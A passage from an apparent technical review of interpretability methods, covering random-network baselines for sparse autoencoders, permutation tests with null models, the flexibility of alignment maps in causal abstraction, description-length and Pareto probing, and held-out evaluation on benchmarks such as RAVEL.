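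In many settings, SAEs on random networks scored about as well as those on the trained one. The gap was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed in larger ones. Only the version with noise embeddings stayed near chance, so a high score on this metric seems to require little more than a consistent vector for each word. The networks with redrawn weights also resembled the trained network more closely than the network at its actual initialisation did, perhaps because their weights had the trained scale.

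The features themselves differed between random and trained models. In the random versions of the largest model, individual features each responded to a single word, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small", which made them easy to describe. One feature in the trained model responded to phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured this difference by the entropy of a feature's activation over tokens, which is low when one token accounts for most of the activation. Entropy rose with depth in trained models but not in random ones.

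A feature that detects the word "authors" could exist in a network that has never learned the concept of a plural. A feature that responds to plural subjects in general, including nouns not used to select it, would be much better evidence that the network has learned that concept.

Some feature-finding methods do less well on random weights. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts in a model's raw dimensions, without training a dictionary. Its average scores were 0.60 to 0.68 on random versions of three models and 0.76 to 0.84 on the trained ones. With a threshold of 0.75, it found none of 175 concepts in two of the random models and 11 in the third. The paper attributes the remaining above-chance performance to similarities between input embeddings that survive random layers.

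### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reversed the arrangement. They kept the trained language model and made part of the SAE random, so their baselines test what the dictionary learned and not what the model learned. They built three:

- In the frozen decoder, each feature's direction is a fixed random vector, and only the encoder learns when to use it.
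- In the frozen encoder, fixed random weights determine what each feature responds to, while its activation threshold and its direction are learned.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, directions start at random and may move, but after every update the training procedure pulls them back to a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting point.

The headline comparison is striking. The baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on classification from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But no single baseline produced all three results. These are the averages over three seeds for one SAE type at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using the better way of drawing the random vectors for each baseline:

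| SAE | Variance explained | Classification | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which does badly at causal editing, and the 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which does worse at classification. Across two models, three layers and two SAE types, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on classification and in 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three seeds, the remaining comparisons don't establish equal performance.

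The causal editing scores should also be compared with the score for an edit that does nothing. They average RAVEL's Cause and Iso scores, so such an edit would get 0.5, from 0 on Cause and 1 on Iso. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is therefore only a quarter of the way from doing nothing to the fully trained SAE. At the other two sites, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54, so the metric could hardly have separated good dictionaries from bad ones.

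The remaining serious challenge is the soft-frozen decoder, which is less random than it sounds. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in a perpendicular direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the constraint allows an alignment with a real feature nearly 30 times what chance would give. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature is almost certain to lie beyond the reach of the constrained vectors, but a useful partial match is still possible. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduced causal editing only to 0.681, though the tighter limit still allows a perpendicular component of 0.31.

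Supervision may also explain part of the result. The editing test trains a mask to select which of the 73,728 features to transfer, and a mask that large can score well even when the dictionary is mediocre. For single-feature classification, Korznikov and colleagues suggest that some features in a dictionary this size will match a concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with artificial data supports the narrower conclusion that SAEs can score well without recovering the right features. They generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with realistic differences in how often each feature occurs. All four SAE types explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. They present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not as a rejection of SAEs, and recommend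 reporting the gap to each baseline separately for every metric.

### Turning the comparison into a test

Comparing against one random network doesn't show how much random networks vary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because they hadn't corrected for the number of places they tested.

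The test runs the same method on B null models and counts how many score at least as high as the real one:

p = (1 + number of null scores ≥ observed score) / (B + 1).

The extra 1 counts the observed score. If the trained model were no different from the null models, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores. With B = 20, it would rank first with probability 1/21, or 0.048, which is the smallest p-value the test can give. If one null model matches the observed score, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095, and the result is no longer significant at the usual 0.05 level. With B = 100, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099.

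By this standard, a comparison with one random network, like Wu and colleagues', can't give a p-value below 0.5, and one with Parra's three couldn't give a p-value below 0.25. Parra instead used a test that also treats the trained seeds as a sample. All five English models beat all three random ones on two datasets, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, because three networks are too few to estimate well how much random networks vary.

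*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies its test to three probing tasks, with B = 100 each time:

| Task | Null | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | All weights random | Every layer beats guessing; none differs significantly from the null |
| Parts of speech, BERT | All weights random | Only the middle layers beat the null |
| Coordinates of places, Pythia-160m | Layers random, embeddings kept | The final layers beat the null |

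The sentiment result is the most striking. The probes use an average over all the tokens in a text, which keeps much of the information about which words occur, even with random weights. Words like "awful" may be enough to beat guessing. But the effect relative to random networks grew in the later layers, and the experiment used only 1,000 sentences, so a larger experiment might well detect a difference.

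The places task shows why the choice of null matters. The trained embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers increased it slightly. Because this null keeps the trained embeddings, the comparison measures what the trained layers add. If the embeddings had also been random, the difference between the model and the null would have included the geographic information in the word vectors.

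The same test works for interventions, with IIA or the log odds-ratio as the score, but the researcher must refit DAS on every null model. Arora and colleagues' full benchmark took about 400 hours of GPU time, so repeating it on 20 null models would take about 8,000 hours. Testing one task on one model takes a modest amount of compute.

The score in the formula can also be the difference between two methods' scores. DAS leads the linear probe by 7.08 on pythia-1b. If DAS led by similar amounts on untrained copies of the same network, the lead would not show which method better finds what the model learned. Testing the difference would compare the methods more directly than testing each one separately.

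### Many layers, many chances

Researchers usually search every layer, and each layer is another chance of a false positive. With 16 layers and a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, if the layers were independent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this by correlating the principal components of each layer of a BERT with random weights with the sentiment of 300 reviews. A few scattered results are "significant" but, according to the paper, would probably not survive a correction for multiple comparisons.

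The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 16 layers this gives 0.003125, or 1/320, so even a perfect result can pass only with at least 319 null models. With B = 20, no layer could pass.

A solution that takes less compute is to search the null models in the same way. The researcher compares the trained model's score at its best layer with each null model's score at its own best layer. This is a single test, so 20 null models are enough, and the null scores benefit from the same search. This test can miss a layer whose score is modest but far above what random networks achieve at that depth. Parra avoided the search by choosing in advance to use the average over all 12 layers as the score. CausalGym's overall score would also need only one test per task and method, provided that the null models get the same search over regions.

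### When success on a random model is not a failure

A method can score well on a random network and still be working properly. If a probe can read the subject's number from an untrained network, the information is there, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had computed it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise notes that the BERT layers that failed its test may still contain plenty of information about parts of speech, much of it inherited from the words themselves.

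Heap and colleagues offer a similar defence of SAEs. If the input vectors are sparse combinations of features, x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros, then a random layer turns x into Wx = (WD)z, which combines the same sparse features along new directions. An SAE that recovers z has therefore described the activations correctly. Their toy experiments suggest that random networks may also make their inputs look sparser than they were, and they leave open whether preserved or added sparsity dominates in transformers. *Position* (2026) lists as an open problem how to distinguish a model's computation from structure in its data in general.

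This defence helps DAS less, because a DAS score is used to support a claim about what the network uses. Intervening on the direction DAS finds in an untrained network changes the output, but the network hasn't learned number agreement, so there is nothing for that direction to explain. IIA on random language models can even reach 100% when a flexible non-linear map replaces the rotation.

An untrained network is also an imperfect substitute for a trained one that lacks a particular mechanism. Training changes how strongly the later layers respond to an intervention, and it may give DAS more or fewer ways to change the output. A trained model tested on a task it can't do is a closer match. One example is CausalGym's dependency under four embedded verbs, where DAS also scores highly.

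## How flexible the map from activations to variables may be

An alignment map is an invertible function φ that turns activations into coordinates, some of which stand for causal variables. DAS uses a rotation, but other maps are possible. To swap a variable, the researcher applies φ to the base and source activations, f(b) and f(s), replaces the base's coordinates for that variable with the source's, and applies φ⁻¹ before the remaining layers run. Researchers can use null models and control tasks to measure how much a search can fit by itself, and they can limit this directly by restricting φ.

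### From neurons to reversible networks

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, compare three classes of map.

The least flexible map is the identity, which leaves the activation unchanged, so each coordinate is a neuron. The search only decides which neurons belong to a variable, adding whichever neuron lowers the loss most. This assumes that the network stores different variables in different neurons, known as the privileged bases hypothesis.

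Linear maps multiply the activation by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the space without stretching it. Ordinary DAS uses this kind of map and assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that a variable occupies a linear subspace such as a line or a plane.

For non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues use a reversible residual network, or RevNet. In its basic form, each layer splits its input into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and computes

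y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂),  y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁),

where F and G are small neural networks. To undo the layer, one computes x₂ = y₂ − G(y₁) and then x₁ = y₁ − F(x₂), so F and G needn't be invertible themselves. Adding layers or widening F and G makes the map more flexible. This class assumes only that the activation contains the variable in some form.

Suppose a two-neuron activation lies on the curve x₁ = x₂² for singular subjects and on x₁ = x₂² + 1 for plural ones. The base input is singular, with activation (4, 2), and the source input is plural, with activation (2, 1). Replacing the base's first neuron value with the source's gives (2, 2), which lies on neither curve. The map y₁ = x₁ − x₂², y₂ = x₂ straightens the curves and turns the two activations into (0, 2) and (1, 1). Making the same replacement in the first coordinate now gives (1, 2), which the inverse map turns into (5, 2), a point on the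 plural curve. If a network stored grammatical number this way, a non-linear map would find it, but a search for one straight direction would not.

Some of this flexibility has no effect on the swap. Rotating the axes within a DAS subspace doesn't change the result, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) proves a general version. Any invertible function that acts within each block, linear or not, preserves every alignment built on those blocks. So does reordering the coordinates, if the record of which coordinate belongs to which variable is updated to match. Every other change of coordinates breaks at least one possible alignment. For example, take two binary coordinates and replace the first with 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. Setting the original first coordinate to 0 now requires copying the second coordinate into the first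 instead of writing in a fixed value. A map's flexibility therefore matters when it lets the map mix coordinates across blocks.

### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter and colleagues prove that with no limit on the map, researchers can align any algorithm for a task with any network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could list them one after another. This holds for texts of finite length.
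2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, some activation makes the network choose each possible output, without a tie.
4. The algorithm fits into the network. Each of its variables can have a neuron of its own, in an order that matches the order of the computation, with at least one neuron per layer left over.
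5. The network solves the task on every unaltered input.

The second assumption is reasonable for transformers, since Sutter and colleagues show that it fails with probability zero under random weights and exact arithmetic. The third assumption can fail in theory, because a language model's output layer may be too narrow to make every word in a large vocabulary the top choice. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this rarely matters in practice.

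The proof constructs the map explicitly. In an example with the number variable N at one layer, the base is "The author near the senators" and the source is "The authors near the senators".

First, we can give a code to every activation that can occur in an ordinary run. Since there are more real numbers than inputs, which are countable, we can choose the codes so that any two activations differ in every coordinate. For example, if the base gets the code (1, 1) and the source gets (2, 2), either coordinate alone identifies the whole sentence.

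Next, we swap the first coordinate, which stands for N. The result is (2, 1), a code that no ordinary run produces. It identifies both sentences, which is enough to work out the counterfactual label, "are".

The last step is to define φ⁻¹(2, 1) as an activation that makes the later layers output "are" and that no other code uses. The third assumption guarantees that an activation with this output exists. Because the network is continuous, small changes to that activation leave the output the same, so there are uncountably many to choose from. There are only countably many mixed codes, so an unused activation is always available and the map stays invertible. Repeating this for every pair of inputs, layer by layer, gives a perfect alignment.

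This construction works even if the network doesn't store number, because the map holds the answers and the network only has to be able to output them. The same recipe works for an odd algorithm that first checks whether the subject and the distractor have the same number, then uses the distractor's number if they do and the opposite if they don't. It also gives the right verb for every sentence, but it makes different predictions about swaps. With "The author near the senators" as the base and "The author near the senator" as the source, swapping N should leave "is" in place because both subjects are singular. Swapping the odd algorithm's variable should produce "are", because the source's nouns match in number and the base's distractor is plural. Both algorithms can still be made to fit perfectly, each with a different map.

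The fifth assumption has a narrow role. A swap between two different inputs creates a new code, which the map can send anywhere. The network's own answer has to be correct only when there is no swap or when an input is swapped with itself. This may explain why, in the experiments, flexible maps also succeed on networks that can't do the task.

### Why the proof doesn't show that anyone can find the map

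The map in the proof is a lookup table with an entry for every pair of inputs. Writing it requires complete knowledge of the network and every input, as well as exact real numbers, which a computer can only approximate. Nearly identical activations may need very different codes. A RevNet, by contrast, is a smooth function with a limited number of weights, fitted by gradient descent to a limited sample of pairs. The theorem sets no limit on the size of the RevNet or the number of pairs needed, and it gives no reason to expect that a map fitted to some pairs will work on others. Sutter and colleagues describe the proof's construction as an extreme form of overfitting.

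The theorem shows that if the definition of alignment allows any invertible map, almost any network can be aligned with almost any algorithm, so being aligned gives no information about either. How much this problem affects real searches is an empirical question.

### Hierarchical equality

The first experiments use the hierarchical equality task from the original DAS paper. The input is two pairs of objects, each object a list of four numbers. The network must output true if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both, and false otherwise. Sutter and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 16 neurons to more than 99% accuracy. They then fitted maps on 1,280,000 interventions and measured IIA on 10,000 new ones, where guessing scores about 50%.

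One hypothesised algorithm computes two variables, "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", and then compares them. With linear maps, IIA for this algorithm was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, as in the original DAS experiments. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, IIA was nearly perfect in all three of the network's layers. A researcher using linear maps would conclude that the network computes the two variables early and has merged them by the third layer, while one using a RevNet would find them in every layer and so learn nothing about their location.

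The most flexible map, a RevNet, also reached an IIA of more than 80% at the first layer of an untrained network with random weights. That is the best of five runs, so a typical run may have scored lower. As the network trained, the IIA of simpler maps rose to a similar level.

A related task offers a better test, because Sutter and colleagues knew the right answer. Let A, B and C be three statements that two objects match. The network must evaluate "(A and B) or (B and C)", which is logically the same as "B and (A or C)". One algorithm computes "A and B" and "B and C" as its variables, and the other computes "B" and "A or C". They trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second, then tested both algorithms on each network at the layer where they had put the variables:

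| Network trained to use | IIA for that algorithm, linear map | IIA for the other algorithm, linear map | IIA for both, RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B", "B and C" | about 100% | about 75% | nearly 100% |
| "B", "A or C" | about 100% | about 65% | about 100% |

The linear map identified the right algorithm both times, but the difference disappeared with the RevNet, which shows that a RevNet can hide a real difference between algorithms. However, the training had forced each variable into a fixed set of neurons, so a linear map was bound to suit these networks. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a linear map would identify the right algorithm in a network that had learned its encoding without that constraint.

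### Indirect object identification

In their second set of experiments, Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. In this task, a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised variable is the order of the names. If the giver is named first, the answer is the second name, and otherwise it is the first. Sutter and colleagues swapped half of the coordinates at the middle layer. The score depends only on which of the two names the model prefers.

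Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learn this task. But with an eight-layer RevNet, IIA was 100% for random versions of all four models and somewhat lower for the fully trained versions of the two small ones. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, the activations of small models concentrate in a few directions, which makes the information harder for the map to extract. If so, a random network can be easier to align than a trained one, and IIA may fall as a model learns.

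They also followed the 410-million-parameter model through training, during which it starts to get the task right at around step 3,000:

| Map | IIA over the course of training |
|---|---|
| RevNet, eight layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including before training |
| RevNet, four layers | High for much of training, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet, one or two layers | Reaches 100% later in training |
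| Linear | Rises roughly with the model's own accuracy, nearly perfect only at the end |

The eight-layer score doesn't measure what the model has learned, since it is the same before and after training. The linear score is much more informative, but it doesn't measure only what the model has learned. It is sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues accept that the linear map may also be learning part of the task.

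Linear maps are more than flexible enough to do so. This model's activations have 1,024 dimensions, so choosing a 512-dimensional subspace to swap involves 512 × 512 = 262,144 degrees of freedom.

### A map that should exist but didn't turn up

On hierarchical equality, Sutter and colleagues tested a third algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable and computes the answer from that variable and the other three objects. If the theorem's assumptions hold, a perfect map exists for this algorithm too, but IIA stayed at about 50% for all three classes of map.

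One possible reason is that the network had lost the identity of the first object, which would violate the second assumption. They compared the activations of 1,280,000 random inputs, repeated this with ten random seeds, and found no two that were identical, so the network seems to have kept this information.

The other possibility is that the RevNet was too small. It could memorise 1,000 training examples, reaching over 99% IIA on them. But when it was trained on the full set of 1,280,000 interventions, IIA never rose above 55%, even on the training examples.

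The geometry of the network's activations makes the long table hard to learn. Sutter and colleagues found that, at the third layer, the closest pair of inputs with the same answer had activations about 0.0003 apart, while the closest pair with different answers was about 0.09 apart, or 270 times as far. The network pushes inputs with the same answer together, so a map that distinguishes them must magnify tiny differences.

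This failure shows that a RevNet of a given size can't fit just anything. But it isn't evidence against the network using the third algorithm, since a larger RevNet might have succeeded. The search can also miss a map because training was too short or went badly. In a random Pythia model with 31 million parameters, the loss stayed flat for thousands of updates and then fell suddenly after about 6,000. Anyone who had stopped earlier would have reported that no map existed. In one of five other training runs of the 410-million-parameter model, the search found no good map even though the model had learned the task, which the paper attributes to poor training of the map.

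### Charging for flexibility in bits

Probing researchers faced the same problem earlier, and their solutions also apply to alignment maps. One is to penalize a method for the flexibility it uses. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces a probe's accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has only the activations. The labels take fewer bits when they are easy to predict from the activations. The total also includes the bits needed to describe the probe, because the receiver can't decode the labels without it.

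There are two ways to count this cost. The variational code pays for the probe's weights directly:

length = KL(β ‖ α) − E [ Σ log₂ p(y | x) ].

Here α is a distribution over weights that the sender and receiver agree on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and E is the average over β. The first term is the code length for the probe, and the second is the code length for the labels once the receiver has the probe. Weights that can be imprecise without harm add little to the first term.

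The online code never sends the probe. Both sides agree on how to train it, and the sender transmits the labels in blocks that end at positions t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S, the last label. The first block has no probe behind it and costs log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of classes. After each block, both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far and use it to encode the next block:

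length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels and the sum runs over i from 1 to S − 1.

Suppose there are 100 sentences to label as singular or plural, sent in blocks that end at 10, 20, 40 and 100. Two probes end up equally good, but probe A learns from fewer examples. To keep the sum simple, let each probe give the correct label the same probability throughout a block:

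| Labels | Probe A: probability | Probe A: bits | Probe B: probability | Probe B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.50 | 10.00 | 0.50 | 10.00 |
| 11–20 | 0.80 | 3.22 | 0.50 | 10.00 |
| 21–40 | 0.90 | 3.04 | 0.60 | 14.74 |
| 41–100 | 0.95 | 4.44 | 0.95 | 4.44 |
| Total | | 20.70 | | 39.18 |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 100 bits. Both probes require far fewer, but B requires nearly twice as many as A because it needed 40 examples to find the pattern.

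Voita and Titov tested this on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tasks, using the probe with two hidden layers that had shown such poor selectivity. Lengths are in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Variational code: real | Variational code: control | Online code: real | Online code: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
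| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 1, the two accuracies are less than six points apart, but the random control labels take more than five times as many bits to encode. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the control labels, yet the real labels still take fewer bits. The two codes give similar results although they calculate code length differently. Voita and Titov also report that code length stayed stable across ten probe settings, so researchers don't have to search for the right probe size as Hewitt and Liang did.

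For an alignment map, the message would contain counterfactual labels. The sender and receiver would both have the frozen network and the activations of every base and source input. They would train the map on the pairs whose labels had already been sent, use it to perform the swaps in the next block, and encode each label in that block using −log₂ p*(label) bits, where p* is the network's output after the swap. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the classical use of minimum description length as preferring the class of models that gives the shorter code. Under this rule, a RevNet would be preferred to a linear map only if it saved more bits on the labels than its flexibility added.

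Each block should introduce new sentences. In the agreement task, the labels of all 20,592 pairs made from 144 sentences follow from just 144 bits, one for the grammatical number of each source sentence. Random blocks of pairs would let a map memorise the sentences early on and then encode the remaining labels in few bits.

A code length also depends on how well the optimiser works. A RevNet whose loss stays flat for thousands of updates will produce a long code, whether the network being studied lacks the variable or the RevNet's training stopped too soon. Sutter and colleagues mention description length as one of the answers from the probing literature but don't calculate it for their maps, so we don't yet know whether it would distinguish their trained networks from their random ones.

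### Plotting accuracy against complexity

*Pareto Probing* (2020), by Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, treats accuracy and complexity separately, whereas a code length combines them into one number. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe in the family is both more accurate and simpler. The optimal probes form a curve, the Pareto frontier, which shows the best accuracy available at each level of complexity. Researchers can then compare whole curves without having to agree on the right probe size.

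The same plot would suit alignment maps, with IIA in place of accuracy. Sutter and colleagues' results for maps of increasing depth already come close to such a plot. In the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, IIA is near its maximum even with a linear map, while the random model reaches that level only with deeper RevNets. Both curves end at 100%, so the two networks differ only in how deep a map they need to get there.

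To summarise a curve in one number, *Pareto Probing* uses the hypervolume, which for two measures is the area under the frontier. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 10. In a trained network, the best maps reach an IIA of 0.95 at complexity 1 and 1.00 at complexity 2. In a random network, they reach 0.50 at 1, 0.60 at 2 and 1.00 at 8. The areas are

trained: 0.95 × 1 + 1.00 × 8 = 8.95,
random: 0.50 × 1 + 0.60 × 6 + 1.00 × 2 = 6.10.

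The area would be infinite without an upper limit on complexity, and the choice of limit affects the comparison. With a limit of 100, the areas would be 98.95 and 96.10, and the two networks would look almost the same.

It is also unclear which measure of complexity to plot. Counting parameters can rank maps in the wrong order. On an activation with 1,024 numbers, a RevNet layer whose functions F and G each have 64 hidden units has about 131,000 weights, while choosing a 512-dimensional subspace involves 262,144 degrees of freedom, so the non-linear map counts as simpler. Depth, width, block size and code length would each give a different curve, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance complexity against accuracy once the map may be non-linear.

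### Should maps be linear?

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps, which blocks the construction in the theorem. This restriction plausibly suits real networks, because the parts of a transformer that read from the residual stream first normalise it and then multiply it by a matrix, so they can easily use a variable that lies along a direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, list work on arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and syntax that assumes linear encoding and reports causal variables. They knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that had turned out to be non-linear.

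That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers who search only with linear maps can find only linear variables. Sutter and colleagues raise this circularity. Their results on indirect object identification incline them towards the linear hypothesis, but they say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument.

There is also direct evidence that some networks encode information non-linearly. The clearest example in both papers comes from Csordás and colleagues, who studied small recurrent networks that repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks encode a symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a magnitude. When a symbol appears twice, information about both positions lies along the same line, so no rotation can put the two positions into separate blocks. Sutter and colleagues also cite a study in which a non-linear probe recovered syntactic structure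 better than a linear one with the same number of parameters.

Other examples are less of a problem for linear maps. Language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A circle lies in a plane, and DAS can swap a plane. Such cases count against methods that use a single direction, but not against linear maps with larger blocks. Claims of non-linearity also call for caution. An early study found that a model trained on moves from the board game Othello represented the board non-linearly, but later work disputed this.

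Maps can be restricted to different degrees. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) builds linear maps into its definition of a representation and limits how far they can stretch a vector, so a map can't succeed by magnifying a tiny difference. However, *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that rotations fail to recover meaningful representations on some tasks. It also warns that more expressive maps, such as a rotation combined with a general linear map, make spurious matches more likely.

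Geiger, Harding and Icard instead compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, a physical system implements almost any computation. They accept this conclusion but deny that it matters much. In their view, if a map gives perfect control over a network in terms of an algorithm, then the network implements that algorithm in a minimal sense, however strange the map, but not every implementation explains the network's behaviour.

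On the account they adopt, a part of a network represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the network uses the information, and the part can be wrong. The last condition is a problem for very flexible maps. If a model sometimes writes "The author near the senators are", the natural explanation is that it has wrongly represented the subject as plural. But an algorithm whose variable is "plural, or singular in one of the sentences the model gets wrong" would match the model perfectly, and under that algorithm the model never makes a mistake. We can speak of errors only if we prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well.

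They argue that an algorithm is explanatory because it predicts behaviour on untested inputs. For example, if a model compares a price with two limits, the same variables should work when the price is in Turkish lira instead of dollars. That is likely only if the map picks out something the network uses on new inputs. Linear maps may often do this, but the right restriction could vary by network type and task.

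One of their supporting points is too broad. They write that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required interventions even with multilayered reversible networks (RevNets). This is true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but for the other algorithms the RevNets learned maps that worked on new test examples. So we can't rule out spurious maps just because maps are hard to find.

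A matched comparison of localization methods should fix the class of map as well as the size of the block. A failed linear search doesn't prove that the variable is absent, and a successful non-linear search needs more support than a high IIA on familiar examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested with names that the map had not seen in training, the alignment with the random model disappeared, while the alignment with the trained model remained.

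## Tests on held-out inputs

A held-out test scores a method on inputs that were not used to fit it. Most localization studies include one, but the test inputs range from new combinations of familiar sentences to a different task. A map that has only memorised its training examples can still pass the easier tests.

### What each kind of split rules out

Suppose a researcher fits a direction for the subject's number on pairs such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators". The table lists possible tests, roughly from weakest to strongest:

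| What is new in the test | Example | Memorised pattern that no longer works |
|---|---|---|
| The pairing of base and source | Two training sentences that were never a pair | The answer for each training pair |
| The nouns | "The pilot near the senators" | A list of which nouns are plural |
| The sentence frame | "The author who met the senators" | A cue from the template, such as the subject's position |
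| The kind of counterfactual | A source that differs from the base only in its distractor | A rule about training pairs, such as "always switch the verb" |
| The task | Choosing between "herself" and "themselves" | A push towards "is" or "are" |

A random split of pairs is a very weak test. Nearly every sentence will occur on both sides, so a map that has memorised one label per sentence can pass. Some tasks have even fewer inputs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies questions such as "what day is three days after Friday?", which combine 7 days with 14 offsets and give only 98 prompts.

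Testing on new kinds of counterfactual matters when all the training pairs differ in the same way. If the source always has the opposite number from the base, the correct answer is always the verb that the model would not have chosen. A flexible map could learn to switch the verb whenever the base and source activations differ, without learning anything about number. A source with the same subject but a different distractor would reveal this, because the verb should stay the same.

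The order is rough because a test can be new in some respects but not others. For example, a test that puts the training nouns in new sentence frames doesn't rule out a memorised list of plural nouns.

### New names on a random model

On indirect object identification, where one of two named people gives the other something, the eight-layer RevNet of Sutter and colleagues had perfect IIA even on random models. The training and test data shared names but no sentences.

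Splitting the data by sentence still allows memorisation, because a test sentence with a new fruit or place can contain a combination of names seen in training. If the data contained 100 names, there would be 9,900 ordered pairs of names and two possible givers for each, or 19,800 combinations. Sutter and colleagues trained on a million interventions, so each combination would serve as the base about 50 times.

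They then repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model at layer 12, with one set of names for training and another for testing. On the random model, they could no longer find an alignment, even with complex maps. On the trained model, the RevNet still reached perfect IIA, and the linear map's IIA was reasonably high.

The perfect score on the random model therefore seems to have depended on familiar names, which couldn't have been detected with the original split. The score on the trained model can't come from a list of names. But this experiment tested only one model size, one layer and one hypothesised algorithm, so it doesn't show that a wrong algorithm would fail on new names in a trained model.

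Sutter and colleagues' experiments on small networks suggest that a wrong algorithm might pass a test on held-out inputs. The objects to compare in these experiments are random, so test inputs almost never repeat training inputs, yet RevNets still scored well on an untrained network and for algorithms that a network didn't use. The RevNets had no names to memorise, so they had probably learned a general way to compare objects from the activations. Testing on new entities can reveal a lookup table, but not a map that has learned to compute the variable itself.

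### New entities and new contexts in RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests methods separately on new entities and new contexts. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Cities are the largest group, with 3,552 entities, six attributes such as country and language, and 150 prompt templates.

In the Entity split, half of the entities go to training, a quarter to development and a quarter to testing, while the templates stay the same. The Context split divides the templates in the same proportions and keeps the entities the same.

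Suppose the base is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is "Tokyo is a large city". Swapping the feature for continent should make the model answer "Asia". The same swap in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The first swap counts towards the Cause score and the second towards Iso. These are the averages of the two scores for Llama2-7B, in percent:

| Method | Labels | New entities | New contexts |
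|---|---|---|---|
| Full-vector swap | none | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | attribute, to choose components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | attribute, to choose features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | attribute | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over neurons | counterfactual | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | counterfactual | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task mask | counterfactual, including untargeted attributes | 53.7 | 53.9 |
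| Multi-task DAS | counterfactual, including untargeted attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Methods with counterfactual labels did best on new entities, and multi-task DAS led on both splits. But it scored 5.5 points lower on new entities than on new contexts, while the full-vector swap, which involves no fitting, scored one point higher on new entities than on new contexts. Some of what multi-task DAS learned therefore seems to apply only to the training entities. Its lead over the SAE was 18.8 points on new contexts and 11.5 on new entities, so a comparison that reused the training entities would have exaggerated its advantage.

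On new entities, PCA, the SAE and the adversarial probe all scored lower than an intervention that did nothing would. Such an intervention would score about 50%, because Huang and colleagues generally kept only prompts that the model answers correctly.

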